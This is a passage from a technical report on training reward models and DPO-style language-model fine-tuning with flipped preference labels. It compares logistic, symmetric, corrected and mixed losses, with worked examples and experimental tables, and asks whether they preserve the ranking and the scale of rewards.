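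This failure depends on which pairs the developer compares. When the two answers in each pair are drawn independently and each answer's reward is fitted separately, the logistic loss ranks answers by their average win rate. Flipped labels shrink every average win rate's distance from one half by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same.

The hinge loss can fail to preserve the ranking even in the running example, where it puts B above C on clean labels but ties them once the flip rate passes about 0.23. The hinge loss is symmetric as long as every score gap stays between -1 and 1, but giving the three answers different scores requires a gap of more than 1 between A and C. Flipped labels increase the loss from that gap because more records contradict it.

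Models that compute rewards from a few features can do much worse. Van Rooyen and colleagues cite a theorem of Long and Servedio (2010) about a family of convex losses that includes the logistic and exponential. For any loss in this family and any flip rate above zero, there is a dataset that a linear classifier could separate perfectly, but minimising the loss on labels flipped at that rate gives a linear classifier that does no better than guessing.

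A loss can avoid this without being symmetric. With the squared loss, flips multiply every pair's best score, 2 eta - 1, by 1 - 2 epsilon. If the model can multiply all its rewards by a constant, as a network with a linear output layer can, the rewards that minimise the loss shrink by the same factor and their ranking stays the same. Van Rooyen and colleagues credit Manwani and Sastry (2013) with showing that the squared loss is robust to flips in linear classifiers. However, this only preserves the ranking the model would have learned from clean labels, which can itself be wrong.

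Limited data is a problem for every loss. The identity concerns only the expected loss. Flips multiply differences in the expected loss by 1 - 2 epsilon but don't shrink the random variation between samples. For B against C, a majority vote of about 10 clean judgements picks the better answer 95% of the time. When 40% of judgements are flipped, the same reliability takes about 310. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is asymptotic and doesn't fully extend to finite samples. Im and Li (2026), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse how performance on new data declines as the flip rate rises, covering several losses including those of DPO and IPO.

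### Flipped labels on handwritten digits

Nishimori and colleagues also ran their handwritten-digit experiment with each of the 10,000 training labels flipped with a fixed probability. The table gives the percentage of new pairs that the network ordered correctly, averaged over five runs. The second column, calculated for this report, gives the percentage of training labels that mark the larger digit as preferred, assuming that all ten digits are equally common. It is 91.4% before any flipping because Bradley-Terry judges sometimes choose the smaller digit.

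| Flip rate | Correct labels | Logistic | Hinge | Unhinged | Ramp | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.4 | 89.8 | 89.4 | 77.7 | 92.2 | 91.2 |
| 0.1 | 83.1 | 80.8 | 81.2 | 76.9 | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| 0.2 | 74.9 | 73.9 | 74.5 | 74.0 | 86.8 | 85.6 |
| 0.3 | 66.6 | 66.2 | 66.5 | 70.0 | 82.2 | 80.9 |
| 0.4 | 58.3 | 58.3 | 57.6 | 61.6 | 70.8 | 68.8 |

At a flip rate of 0.4, the ramp and sigmoid losses outperform the logistic loss by 12.5 and 10.5 points respectively. The standard deviations at that rate are between 0.4 and 2.0 points, so these gaps are unlikely to be due to chance.

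After 100 passes, the networks had probably fitted the wrong labels along with the right ones, which would explain the logistic loss's decline. At every flip rate, the accuracy of both the logistic and hinge losses stays within 2.3 points of the share of correct labels. A network that answered each new pair by copying the label of a similar training pair would score about the same. Compression can't explain the decline, because the pairs are random, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough network the logistic loss would order the digits correctly even with 40% flips.

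Flipped records probably do less harm under the ramp and sigmoid losses because of the slopes of these losses. When a network correctly scores one image 5 higher than another, a flipped record of that pair has z = -5. The logistic loss has a slope of -0.993 there, about twice as steep as at zero, so the flipped record has a large effect on training. The sigmoid loss has a slope of only -0.007, compared with -0.25 at zero, and the ramp loss is flat below z = -1, so under these losses the record has little or no effect.

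The unhinged loss is symmetric, but its slope is the same everywhere, so symmetry doesn't require a vanishing slope. At a flip rate of 0.4 it leads the logistic loss by only 3.3 points, although its poor result without flips makes the comparison hard to interpret. The experiment didn't include the Savage loss, which would help to separate the effects of the two properties because it flattens out for very negative z but isn't symmetric.

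The length of training may also matter. Most developers train for a single pass, which gives a network less opportunity to memorise wrong labels than 100 passes do. Stopping each network at its best validation score would show how much of the 12.5-point lead remains.

### Flipped labels in language models

In their language-model experiments, Nishimori and colleagues used SymPO, their version of DPO with a symmetric loss, to train Llama-3.2 3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. They sampled 20,000 training pairs each from Anthropic HH, a set of dialogues labelled by people, and UltraFeedback, whose labels come from GPT-4's ratings. They first trained the model on the preferred answers, then made one training pass over the pairs. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the model's answers to 1,024 test prompts were more helpful than reference answers.

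One of the baselines was the loss from *ROPO* (2024), which mixes the logistic and sigmoid losses. The full ROPO method also filters out suspect records, but the comparison omitted that step. The table gives win rates in percent, averaged over ten sets of generated answers.

| Loss | HH, no flips | HH, 20% | HH, 40% | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 20% | UltraFeedback, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
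| Logistic (DPO) | 84.5 | 81.8 | 79.6 | 60.3 | 58.3 | 55.5 |
| ROPO | 86.3 | 83.6 | 81.2 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| Ramp | 85.5 | 85.1 | 79.7 | 61.2 | 62.1 | 59.5 |
| Sigmoid | 85.8 | 84.4 | 82.1 | 63.3 | 63.5 | 60.7 |

The sigmoid loss beats DPO in every column. Without added flips, it leads by 1.3 points on HH and 3.0 on UltraFeedback. At 40% flips, it leads by 2.5 and 5.2 points, so the added flips account for only about 1 to 2 points of the lead. The rest could reflect errors already in the datasets or something unrelated to errors. The ramp loss shows no such gain on HH, where adding 40% flips lowers its result more than DPO's.

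The ten sets of answers came from different random seeds for generation, not from separate training runs. The reported standard deviations of 0.8 to 2.2 points and the significance tests therefore leave out variation between training runs.

These differences are much smaller than those on the digits. One likely reason is that training made only a single pass. Another may be that DPO's scores stay close to zero, since SymPO and DPO both multiply the log ratios by 0.1. Every smooth loss is almost a straight line near zero, so the logistic loss is nearly symmetric there: phi(z) + phi(-z) rises by only 4% between scores of 0 and 0.5. Van Rooyen and colleagues prove a related result, that a strong enough penalty on large weights makes most standard losses robust to flipped labels. The second explanation remains a guess without the sizes of the trained scores.

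The experiment may not have tested the rDPO baseline fairly. rDPO corrects the logistic loss using the true flip rate, which the team supplied, but it did no better than DPO. The formula for rDPO in the paper's appendix adds a term that it should subtract. If the experiment used the formula as printed, it didn't test rDPO. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, which used a base model of the same size from the same Llama family, rDPO beat DPO by 14.6 points on HH with 40% of the labels flipped.

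Wang and colleagues also found larger drops in performance from flipped labels in general. When they flipped 40% of the labels, their DPO win rate on HH fell 15.6 points, from 85.4% to 69.8%, compared with a drop of 4.9 points for Nishimori and colleagues. IPO, which uses the squared loss, fell by less than DPO in three of Wang and colleagues' four combinations of model and dataset, which is consistent with the squared loss's resistance to flips.

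Their tests of separate reward models show that flipped labels damage the ranking itself. A language model wrote 20 answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the one with the highest reward, and GPT-5 compared it with the language model's default answer. For a reward model based on Qwen3 1.7B and trained on HH with the logistic loss, the win rate fell from 63.4% to 43.9% when 40% of the labels were flipped, so its picks were worse than the default. Compression that preserves the order of the rewards can't explain this drop, because it doesn't change which answer has the highest reward.

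Neither team measured how well a trained reward model recovers reward gaps. Nishimori and colleagues could have done so in the digit experiment, where the true gaps are known, but they report only how often the order was right.

### Errors that favour one side

All these experiments flipped both labels at the same rate. Real errors often favor one answer, for instance when unsure judges pick the one they read first. Nishimori and colleagues model this with one flip rate for records where the judge prefers the first answer and another for records where the judge prefers the second. They claim that this asymmetric noise is equivalent to symmetric noise at the average of the two rates, weighted by how often judges prefer each answer.

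A single pair can test the claim. Suppose judges always see two answers in the same order and truly prefer the first 30% of the time. Judgements for the first answer are always recorded correctly, but 40% of judgements for the second are flipped. The first answer then appears to win 0.3 + 0.7 x 0.4 = 58% of the time. The formula gives an equivalent symmetric flip rate of 0.28, at which the first answer would appear to win only 41% of the time. Minimising the sigmoid loss on the labels with asymmetric flips ranks the worse answer first, so the guarantee that noisy and clean labels have the same minimiser fails.

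The proof swaps the order of the answers in a random half of the records and reverses their labels to match. This step is correct and doesn't change the risk. It makes the flip rates of the two labels equal on average across the dataset, but the identity for symmetric losses requires the same flip rate within every pair, for judgements in either direction. Swapping the answers after the judge has chosen cannot make the rates equal within a pair, because the same wrong answer is still marked as the winner in each mistaken record.

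With these flip rates, an answer in first position appears to have a majority whenever more than one sixth of judges truly prefer it. The risk of learning the wrong ranking is therefore greatest where judges disagree. If judges always agree about a pair and both flip rates are below one half, most of the pair's records still show the right winner, and the ramp and sigmoid losses can recover the true ranking.

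A developer can fix this by randomising the order of the answers before the judges see them. In the example, the answer that 30% of judges prefer appears to win 58% of the time in first position. In second position it appears to win only 18% of the time, because 40% of the judgements in its favour now flip. The average is 38%, the same as a symmetric flip rate of 0.2 would produce. In general, random order replaces the two flip rates for each pair with a symmetric rate equal to their average.

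Showing the two answers in random order helps only with a bias towards a position. Nishimori and colleagues motivate asymmetric noise with an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers to those of an older model, regardless of quality. This annotator chooses GPT-4's answer wherever it appears. The example also falls outside their assumption that both flip rates are below one half, because the annotator mislabels every pair in which the older model's answer is better. Such labels contain no information about which answer is better, so no loss could recover the true preferences from them.

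Nishimori and colleagues repeat in the abstract of their journal version that asymmetric noise "can be effectively treated as symmetric noise". This is true if the two items in each pair were in random order when the judges chose.

Charoenphakdee and colleagues study a related problem in which asymmetric errors are harmless. The learner has a set of mostly positive items and a set of mostly negative ones, and forms pairs by drawing one item from each. If 80% of the first set and 30% of the second are truly positive, the risk of a symmetric loss is K/4 plus half the clean risk, so the minimiser doesn't change. The errors concern single items, and random pairing spreads them evenly. In preference data, the judge's mistake is about the pair itself, so no later pairing step spreads the errors.

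### Errors that depend on the pair

Assuming a single flip rate is unrealistic even without a bias towards one side. Nishimori and colleagues note that annotators are more likely to mislabel similar answers than very different ones. The researchers leave such errors to future work.

Symmetric losses keep part of the guarantee when each pair has its own flip rate, the same for both labels. The flips multiply each pair's part of the clean risk by 1 minus twice its rate and add a constant, so if every rate is below one half, the same item in each pair is still preferred. The ramp and sigmoid losses then still reach the true ranking with unlimited data, provided that every pair appears and the model can represent the ranking with reward gaps as large as needed. But different flip rates change the relative weights of the pairs, which can change which pairs the model gets wrong if it can't order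 them all correctly.

Nothing protects a pair whose label is flipped more than half the time. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this harder case in *When Human Preferences Flip*. They computed a flip probability for each pair from features such as answer length, and reversed the label whenever the probability exceeded 0.8, so an affected pair always has the wrong label. They then trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, and measured how often its DPO-style rewards ordered unflipped test pairs correctly.

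With 40% of the labels reversed, accuracy on UltraFeedback fell from 68.2% to 51.9% for DPO and from 70.8% to 54.1% for ROPO. These scores are about what we would expect if the models had learned the reversed labels as real preferences. A model that was right on 68.2% of pairs and then reversed its judgement on 40% of them would score 53.6%. On a second dataset, HH Golden, DPO fell from 98.9% to 58.6%, and the same calculation gives 59.8%.

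Xu and colleagues' method, which learns a flip probability for each pair during training, kept 70.8% on UltraFeedback and 98.8% on HH Golden. The test favoured this method because it estimated flips from the lengths of the answers, and those lengths had also helped to generate the flips. Xu and colleagues didn't test a purely symmetric loss, but ROPO, which contains the sigmoid loss, did only slightly better than DPO. A symmetric loss depends only on the score and the label of each record, so it can't distinguish a systematic reversal from a real preference.

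## Can a loss resist wrong labels and still give the reward scale?

A strong preference with some labels flipped can produce the same data as a weaker preference with correct labels. A loss that gives a pair the same score with or without flips must therefore give both preferences the same score. If the score stays the same at every flip rate below one half, it can show only which answer is more popular.

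For a single pair, no fixed loss can both resist flipped labels completely and give the reward scale. To do both, a method needs extra information, such as the flip rate, the identity of each annotator, some clean comparisons or a measure of how strong each preference is.

Splitting the loss in two shows where the conflict comes from. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, prove that every loss is the sum of a symmetric loss and a part that doesn't depend on the label, and that this split is unique up to constants. For a loss phi on pairs, the symmetric part is S(z) = (phi(z) - phi(-z))/2 and the other part is N(z) = (phi(z) + phi(-z))/2. With flipped labels, the expected loss of a pair at score v is

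N(v) + (1 - 2 epsilon)(2 eta - 1) S(v).

For the logistic loss, S(z) is -z/2, which is the unhinged loss up to a constant and a factor. Minimising S alone would push the score towards the majority's choice without limit. The other part, N(z) = ln(exp(z/2) + exp(-z/2)), penalises large scores, and the balance between the two sets the scale. Flipped labels shrink the factor in front of S, so the two parts balance at a smaller score. In a symmetric loss N is constant, so there is no balance for flips to shift, but the loss also can't recover the scale.

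### Correcting for a known flip rate

A developer who knows epsilon can undo the shrinkage by dividing S by 1 - 2 epsilon. The corrected loss is

N(z) + S(z)/(1 - 2 epsilon) = ((1 - epsilon) phi(z) - epsilon phi(-z)) / (1 - 2 epsilon).

Natarajan and colleagues introduced this correction for classification in 2013. The corrected loss averages to phi(z) over the flips, so any reward function's risk under the corrected loss on noisy labels equals its risk under phi on clean labels. With the logistic loss, the correction restores the exact reward gaps. With the squared loss, it restores only the distorted gaps that clean labels would have given. With a symmetric loss, it only rescales the loss and adds a constant.

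*Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) applies the correction to DPO to get rDPO, and shows that it also works for separate reward models. With the logistic loss, the corrected loss simplifies to ln(1 + exp(-z)) - epsilon z/(1 - 2 epsilon). At a flip rate of epsilon = 0.2, the second term is -z/3.

"Provably Robust DPO" tested rDPO on film reviews written by a GPT-2 model, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward and 40% of the 10,000 training labels flipped. After 1,000 steps, rDPO reached a mean reward of 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels, while DPO on the flipped labels reached 0.88. In the version with a separate reward model, the correction raised the mean reward from 0.78 to 0.94. Before the flips, however, the review that the classifier scored higher won every comparison, so the labels held no information about the size of the reward gaps, and the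 experiment could not test whether rDPO recovers the scale.

Wang and colleagues correct for flips in a different way. Their loss for reward models is

-ln((exp(z) + a) / (exp(z) + 1)), with a = epsilon/(1 - epsilon).

Apart from a constant, this is the negative log of the probability of the recorded label under the Bradley-Terry model with flips. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues considered this likelihood but rejected it as biased, because its average over flips differs from the logistic loss. That bias affects the value of the loss but not the location of its minimum. For A against B at a flip rate of 0.2, the loss is lowest where 0.2 + 0.6 sigma(v) equals the recorded probability, 0.728, which happens only at the true gap of 2. The true rewards minimize the loss for every pair, so this loss also allows exact recovery.

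The corrected logistic loss never levels off, even on records that the model already fits well. Its slope is at least 1/3 in size at a flip rate of 0.2 and at least 2 at 0.4. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues point out that a flipped record therefore pushes the model in the wrong direction harder than it does under DPO. By contrast, the loss of Wang and colleagues flattens when the model strongly contradicts a record, so such records have little effect. As epsilon approaches one half, the unhinged term dominates the corrected logistic loss, while the loss of Wang and colleagues, suitably rescaled, approaches the sigmoid loss.

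This difference may explain why the likelihood loss did better in Wang and colleagues' tests, in which a reward model picked the best of 20 answers. With Llama-3.2-3B, win rates averaged over two datasets and three flip rates were 75.5% for the logistic loss, 75.7% for the corrected logistic loss and 79.4% for their own. With Qwen3 1.7B, they were 63.9%, 65.9% and 70.1%. These results show better rankings but don't show whether the gaps between rewards were the right size.

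Nishimori and colleagues found that rDPO did no better than DPO, but this is weak evidence either way because they may have run the wrong loss. Their printed rDPO formula adds epsilon phi(-z) where it should subtract it, which would make their baseline equal to cDPO multiplied by a constant. cDPO trains on softened labels, which shrinks S a second time instead of restoring it. The wrong sign could be a misprint, since their proofs state the corrected loss with the right sign and they can't have run every formula as printed. Their cDPO formula has its two weights swapped, so without flipped labels it would have trained the model to prefer the rejected answers, but cDPO won 84.3% of comparisons on HH, against 84.5% for DPO.

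### A wrong flip rate and too few records

Suppose the true flip rate is 0.2 and the developer assumes a rate e. Both corrections then replace 2 eta - 1 with 0.6/(1 - 2e) times its value. For pairs scored separately, with unlimited data, the best scores are:

| Assumed flip rate | True gap 1 | True gap 2 | True gap 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 1.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.72 | 1.30 | 1.65 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
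| 0.25 | 1.25 | 3.10 | no finite score |

If the assumed rate of wrong labels is too low, the reward gaps stay partly compressed. Assuming too high a rate is worse. At an assumed rate of 0.25, no answer should win more than 75% of its recorded comparisons with another, but A beats C in 77.2% of theirs, so the loss keeps falling as the gap between their rewards grows. If a reward model trains on the three pairs equally often with the corrected logistic loss, A's reward rises without limit once the assumed rate reaches 0.25.

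Wang and colleagues claim that their loss still reaches the right solution when the assumed flip rate is too high, and they advise setting it high enough to cover the possible noise. Their theory assumes that the better answer would win every comparison without flipped labels. The correct reward gap is then infinite, so no assumed rate can make the learned gap too large. With Bradley-Terry judges, a rate set too high still gives the right order but not the right gaps. At an assumed rate of 0.4, none of the three pairs has a finite best score, and the loss preserves only the ranking, as the sigmoid loss does.

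Overcorrection may also have affected the experiments in *ROPO*. With 40% of the labels flipped, rDPO beat DPO in all six combinations of model and dataset, by 0.5 to 10.8 points. Without added flips, it lost to DPO in all six, by 0.6 to 3.6 points. The team chose rDPO's assumed flip rate from a list that seems to have started at 0.1, which would have ruled out a rate of zero, the setting that leaves the labels uncorrected.

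Even with the correct flip rate, rDPO can't recover the information lost to flipped labels. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove an upper bound on rDPO's error that grows by a factor of 1/(1 - 2 epsilon), where epsilon is the flip rate. For models linear in fixed features, they conclude that rDPO needs about 1/(1 - 2 epsilon)^2 times as many records as DPO with clean labels. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 0.2 and 25 times at 0.4.

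For repeated judgements of a single pair, those factors are right when the answers are evenly matched, and they grow as the gap widens. For a true gap of 3, matching the precision of clean labels takes about 11 times as many judgements at a flip rate of 0.2 and about 134 times as many at 0.4. The corrected loss can also have no finite minimum, and so give no finite estimate of the gap. With 100 judgements of A against C and a flip rate of 0.2, this happens whenever A wins at least 80 of the recorded comparisons, which is about 29% of the time.

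### Generalised cross-entropy

Developers who don't know the flip rate sometimes use a loss between the logistic and sigmoid losses. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, proposed such a family for classification. For pairs of answers, it is

phi(z) = (1 - sigma(z)^q)/q, with q between 0 and 1.

As q approaches 0 this becomes the logistic loss, and at q = 1 it is the sigmoid loss. Its derivative is -sigma(z)^q sigma(-z). Setting the slope of the expected loss to zero gives

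eta/(1 - eta) = (sigma(v)/sigma(-v))^(1 - q) = exp((1 - q)v),

so the best score is the log odds divided by 1 - q. With clean labels and Bradley-Terry judges, these scores add up across pairs, and multiplying the learned rewards by 1 - q recovers every gap exactly. At q = 0.7, for example, the scores for gaps of 1, 2 and 3 are 3.3, 6.7 and 10.

The alpha-loss of Sypherd and colleagues is the same family with q written as 1 - 1/alpha. The score that minimizes its expected loss is alpha times the log odds. Setting alpha to 1 gives the logistic loss, and setting it to 1/2 gives the exponential loss.

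At any q below 1, this family's best score follows the recorded probability, so the family does not combine the scale of the logistic loss with the sigmoid loss's resistance to wrong labels. With 20% of labels flipped, multiplying the scores by 1 - q gives gaps of 0.57, 0.99 and 1.22, the same compressed gaps as the logistic loss. Flips can also reverse the same rankings as they do under the logistic loss. In the earlier example with true rewards of 4.1 for A, 4 for B, 0 for C and 2 for D, if the data compare only A with C, C with D and D with B, every q below 1 puts B above A.

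Any protection must therefore come from how flipped records affect a model with limited data or capacity. Zhang and Sabuncu explain that cross-entropy, the general form of the logistic loss, gives extra weight to records with labels to which the model assigns low probability. This helps when labels are clean but leads the model to fit wrong ones. With q = 0.7, the slope of their loss at z = -5 is -0.030, about a tenth of its size at z = 0, whereas the logistic slope roughly doubles in size between z = 0 and z = -5.

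A higher q gives more of this protection but also stretches the scores. At q = 0.9 the scores are ten times the true gaps, and at q = 0.99 they are a hundred times. In their digit experiment, Nishimori and colleagues limited rewards to between -20 and 20, while the true rewards ran from 0 to 9. A network with those limits couldn't represent all the stretched scores once q passed 0.775. In DPO, the stretch would also change the trained language model, because the score is the difference in log ratios times a constant. Dividing that constant by 1 - q would compensate.

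Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*, note that existing versions of generalised cross-entropy are non-convex and tend to underfit complex datasets. They propose a convex version and report better calibration with noisy labels, meaning that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies more closely. They tested it on ordinary classification, not on preferences. Lemire Paquin and colleagues instead keep only the symmetric part of generalised cross-entropy. For pairs, this gives a family of losses that runs from the unhinged loss at q = 0 to the sigmoid loss at q = 1. Every loss in the family has the guarantee against flipped labels, but none recovers the reward scale.

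### Mixing the logistic and sigmoid losses

*ROPO* adds the two losses, giving the sigmoid loss alpha times as much weight as the logistic loss. Its main experiments use alpha = 14. (This alpha is unrelated to the alpha-loss.) The team keeps some logistic loss because it leads to less extreme preference probabilities, which they suggest could help avoid discrimination against minorities.

With s = sigma(v), the derivative test gives the odds

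eta/(1 - eta) = exp(v) (1 + alpha(1 - s)) / (1 + alpha s).

The right-hand side rises strictly with v for every positive alpha, so any amount of logistic loss makes the mixture a CPE loss. But its link is no longer a stretched sigmoid. Near zero, the score is (1 + alpha/2) times the log odds, or eight times the log odds for alpha = 14. For very large gaps, the score is the log odds plus ln(1 + alpha), which is about 2.7 for the same alpha.

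At alpha = 14, the best scores for true gaps of 1, 2 and 3 are therefore 3.25, 4.56 and 5.66. The first two add up to 7.81, far above 5.66. A reward model trained on the three pairs equally often converges to 4.27 for A above B and 3.11 for B above C, so the ratio between the gaps is 1.4 instead of 2. Multiplying the rewards by a constant can't correct that ratio. Generalised cross-entropy avoids the problem on clean labels, so it is the better compromise for a developer who wants to recover the scale.

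During training, ROPO's filter discards the records with the highest losses, usually the top 20%. In a test on summaries of forum posts, 60% of the records with the highest ROPO losses had flipped labels, compared with about 34% of those with the highest DPO losses. For Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with 40% of labels flipped, the win rate was 82.7% with DPO, 86.3% with the mixed loss, and 88.1% with the mixed loss and filtering.

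Filtering can remove the evidence for the reward scale even when the loss would preserve the scale. A model with the right ranking assigns high losses to records in which judges chose the worse answer, and these records are the only evidence for the size of a gap. In the running example, judges choose the worse answer in 14.5% of clean comparisons. Discarding the 20% of comparisons with the highest losses would remove all of these records and make every preference look unanimous.

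### Estimating how reliable each annotator is

A softer approach weights each record by the probability that its label is correct. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates these weights together with each annotator's reliability, the probability that their labels are correct. The 2025 preprint describes the procedure, which is an example of the expectation-maximisation algorithm. The first step uses the current model and reliabilities to calculate the probability that each label is correct. The second step updates the reliabilities and trains the model on a weighted loss, in which a label with a 35% chance of being correct counts as 0.35 of a vote for the recorded winner and 0.65 of a vote for the other answer. The two steps repeat.

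Suppose the reliability is 0.8 and the model has the right gap of 2 between A and B. A recorded vote for B then has a 35% chance of being correct, and a vote for A has a 97% chance. If each vote is weighted by that chance, A gets 88.1% of the total weight, which is the true preference probability. The weights keep the right share of sincere votes for the worse answer, while ROPO's filter would discard those votes.

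With a single reliability for everyone, this procedure maximises the same likelihood as the loss of Wang and colleagues, but it learns the flip rate from the data. A single pair can't reveal that rate. Three pairs can, because flips stop the log odds from adding up. If m, n and l are the values of 2p - 1 for A against B, B against C and A against C, where p is the recorded probability, the Bradley-Terry model implies

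(1 - 2 epsilon)^2 = m n l/(m + n - l).

In the running example with 20% flips, m, n and l are 0.457, 0.277 and 0.543. The formula gives 0.36, which implies a flip rate of 0.2, the correct value.

The estimate needs accurate data and large gaps. If the recorded probability for A against C is off by 0.01, the estimated flip rate becomes 0.18 or 0.22. If the true gaps were a tenth as large, m + n - l would be less than 0.0005, and the same 0.01 error would make the estimate useless. RE-PO's theoretical guarantee is also conditional. Cao and colleagues show that the method recovers the true reliabilities if it has unlimited data and the model is perfectly calibrated, but assuming perfect calibration means assuming much of what a developer is trying to learn.

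Sincere disagreement can look the same as unreliability. If 20% of judges valued every answer in exactly the opposite way to the others, their votes would produce the same overall records as flipping 20% of the labels. RE-PO could then give these judges a reliability close to zero and recover the majority's reward scale by counting each of their votes for B as a vote for A.

Cao and colleagues applied the method to DPO, IPO and two other training methods, using Mistral and Llama 3 models. They report gains of up to 7.0% in win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test that compares models' answers to general requests. Win rates don't measure whether the learned gaps are correct.

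### Restoring the scale after training

Another option is to train with a symmetric loss and then use a small set of clean comparisons to set the scale. The simplest version multiplies all the learned rewards by the constant that minimises the logistic loss on the clean set. In the running example, about 300 clean judgements spread evenly over the three pairs are enough to estimate this constant with a standard error of 10%, if the learned gaps are already proportional to the true ones.

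With a symmetric loss, though, there is no reason to expect the learned gaps to be proportional to the true ones. The ramp loss can learn rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C. Multiplying these by the best constant gives gaps of 1.45, 1.45 and 2.91, while the true gaps are 2, 1 and 3. Fitting an increasing curve to the rewards instead of a constant could correct all three gaps, but it would need clean comparisons across the whole range of rewards. It also couldn't separate two answers with the same learned reward but different true rewards.

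With a known flip rate, Wang and colleagues offer a formula that needs no clean labels. It converts a gap g learned by the logistic loss from noisy labels into

ln((exp(g) - a) / (1 - a exp(g))).

They note that the formula cannot be used directly in reinforcement learning, which requires a reward for each answer rather than a gap for each recorded pair. The formula is also exact only when every pair has its own score, whereas a reward model's gaps must be differences between rewards. With 20% of labels flipped, the reward model in the running example learns gaps of 0.88, 0.47 and 1.35, which the formula turns into 1.68, 0.82 and 4.60. The correction therefore belongs in the loss during training.

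### Collecting evidence of preference strength

Besides each judge's choice, developers can collect signs of how strong the preference is, such as response times. ResponseRank, the method of Kaufmann and colleagues, uses these signs. People tend to answer faster when their preference is stronger, but some people are faster than others, and long texts take longer to read. ResponseRank therefore compares response times only within groups of similar judgements, for example those by the same judge.

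Within each group, it ranks the comparisons from fastest to slowest and adds an artificial item with a score of 0 at the bottom. Training then fits the reward gaps to this ranking with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to longer rankings. Suppose two comparisons have learned reward gaps of 2 and 1. The loss is 0.72 if the judge answered the first faster and 1.53 if the judge answered the second faster. The logistic loss totals 0.44 in both cases because it ignores response times. A group with one comparison gives the ordinary logistic loss, so developers can mix records with and without response times.

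In simulations with known rewards, ResponseRank matched the logistic loss with 61% to 83% of the data. Shuffling the response times removed this advantage, so it came from the times themselves. To measure how well a model learns the sizes of the gaps between rewards, the paper introduces the Pearson distance correlation, which is the correlation between the absolute true gaps and the absolute learned gaps over randomly drawn pairs. It equals 1 when the learned gaps are proportional to the true ones, but a model can score high even when some relative gaps are wrong. For example, if the true rewards of A, B and C are 3, 1 and 0, learned rewards of 2, 1 and 0 score 0.96, although they make the gap between A and B equal to the gap between B and C when it should be twice as large.

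The correlation also doesn't depend on the unit of reward, and the unit that ResponseRank learns depends partly on how consistently response times follow preference strength. Applying sigma to its reward gaps may not give the preference probability, so a developer who needs probabilities would still have to set the unit with clean comparisons. Response times also don't show which labels are wrong. If someone with a strong preference quickly clicks the wrong button, ResponseRank treats the record as strong evidence for the worse answer.

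## Does the size of the reward matter in practice?

Whether the size of the reward matters depends on how a developer uses it. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to a prompt and a reward model picks the one with the highest reward. Only the order of the rewards affects this choice, so rewards of 3, 1 and 0 for answers A, B and C have the same effect as 2, 1 and 0 or 101, 100 and 0. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is always optimal for best-of-n sampling.

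In best-of-n sampling, the number of samples determines how strongly the output favors higher-reward responses, which in other methods depends on the size of the reward. If the language model writes responses A, B and C, ranked in that order, equally often and n is 4, the user gets A 80% of the time, B 19% and C 1%. B is 15 times as likely as C whether 99% of judges prefer B to C or only 51% do.

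### Maximising reward with a penalty

RLHF usually maximises the average reward minus beta times the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference model. The policy pi* that achieves the maximum is

pi*(a) = pi_ref(a) exp(r(a)/beta) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. To see why, solve this formula for r(a) and substitute the result into the objective. For any policy pi, the objective becomes beta ln Z minus beta times the divergence of pi from pi*, which is highest when the two policies are the same.

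By this formula, training multiplies the odds of a over b by exp((r(a) - r(b))/beta). The table shows the effect on the running example when the reference model gives the three answers equal probability and beta is 1. The learned rewards come from the earlier calculations for clean labels and unlimited data, and the ramp rows are three of the many solutions the ramp loss allows. The last two columns use the true rewards of 3, 1 and 0.

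| Loss and learned rewards | A | B | C | Average true reward | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Logistic: 3, 1, 0 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 2.65 | 2.07 |
| Exponential: 1.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 2.12 | 1.92 |
| Squared: 1.01, 0.36, 0 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 1.87 | 1.78 |
| Ramp: 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 2.24 | 1.97 |
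| Ramp: 101, 100, 0 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 2.46 | 1.95 |
| Ramp: 101, 1, 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 | 1.90 |

With the ramp loss, A's probability can be anywhere from 0.67 to almost 1. The last ramp policy has the highest average reward in the table, but it moves further from the reference model than the objective justifies.

If a loss multiplies all the rewards by a common factor, a developer can correct for this by adjusting beta. With beta at 0.5, the exponential-loss rewards give exactly the policy in the logistic row. The squared loss also does well in this example when beta is 0.33, giving probabilities of 0.84, 0.12 and 0.04.

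But no beta corrects rewards whose spacing is badly distorted. If the true rewards of A, B and C are 6, 1 and 0, the squared loss gives a gap of 0.84 between A and B and 0.31 between B and C. A beta of 0.31 gives the right odds of B over C, but it multiplies the odds of A over B by only 15 instead of 148. The same beta also applies to every prompt, including prompts with gaps of very different sizes.

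Tang and colleagues give some evidence that differences between losses shrink after tuning. They trained language models with several DPO-like losses and found similar trade-offs between performance and distance from the reference model, although the best beta differed a lot between losses. On a summarisation task, the losses also performed similarly once each had a suitable beta.

### What does a correct ranking guarantee?

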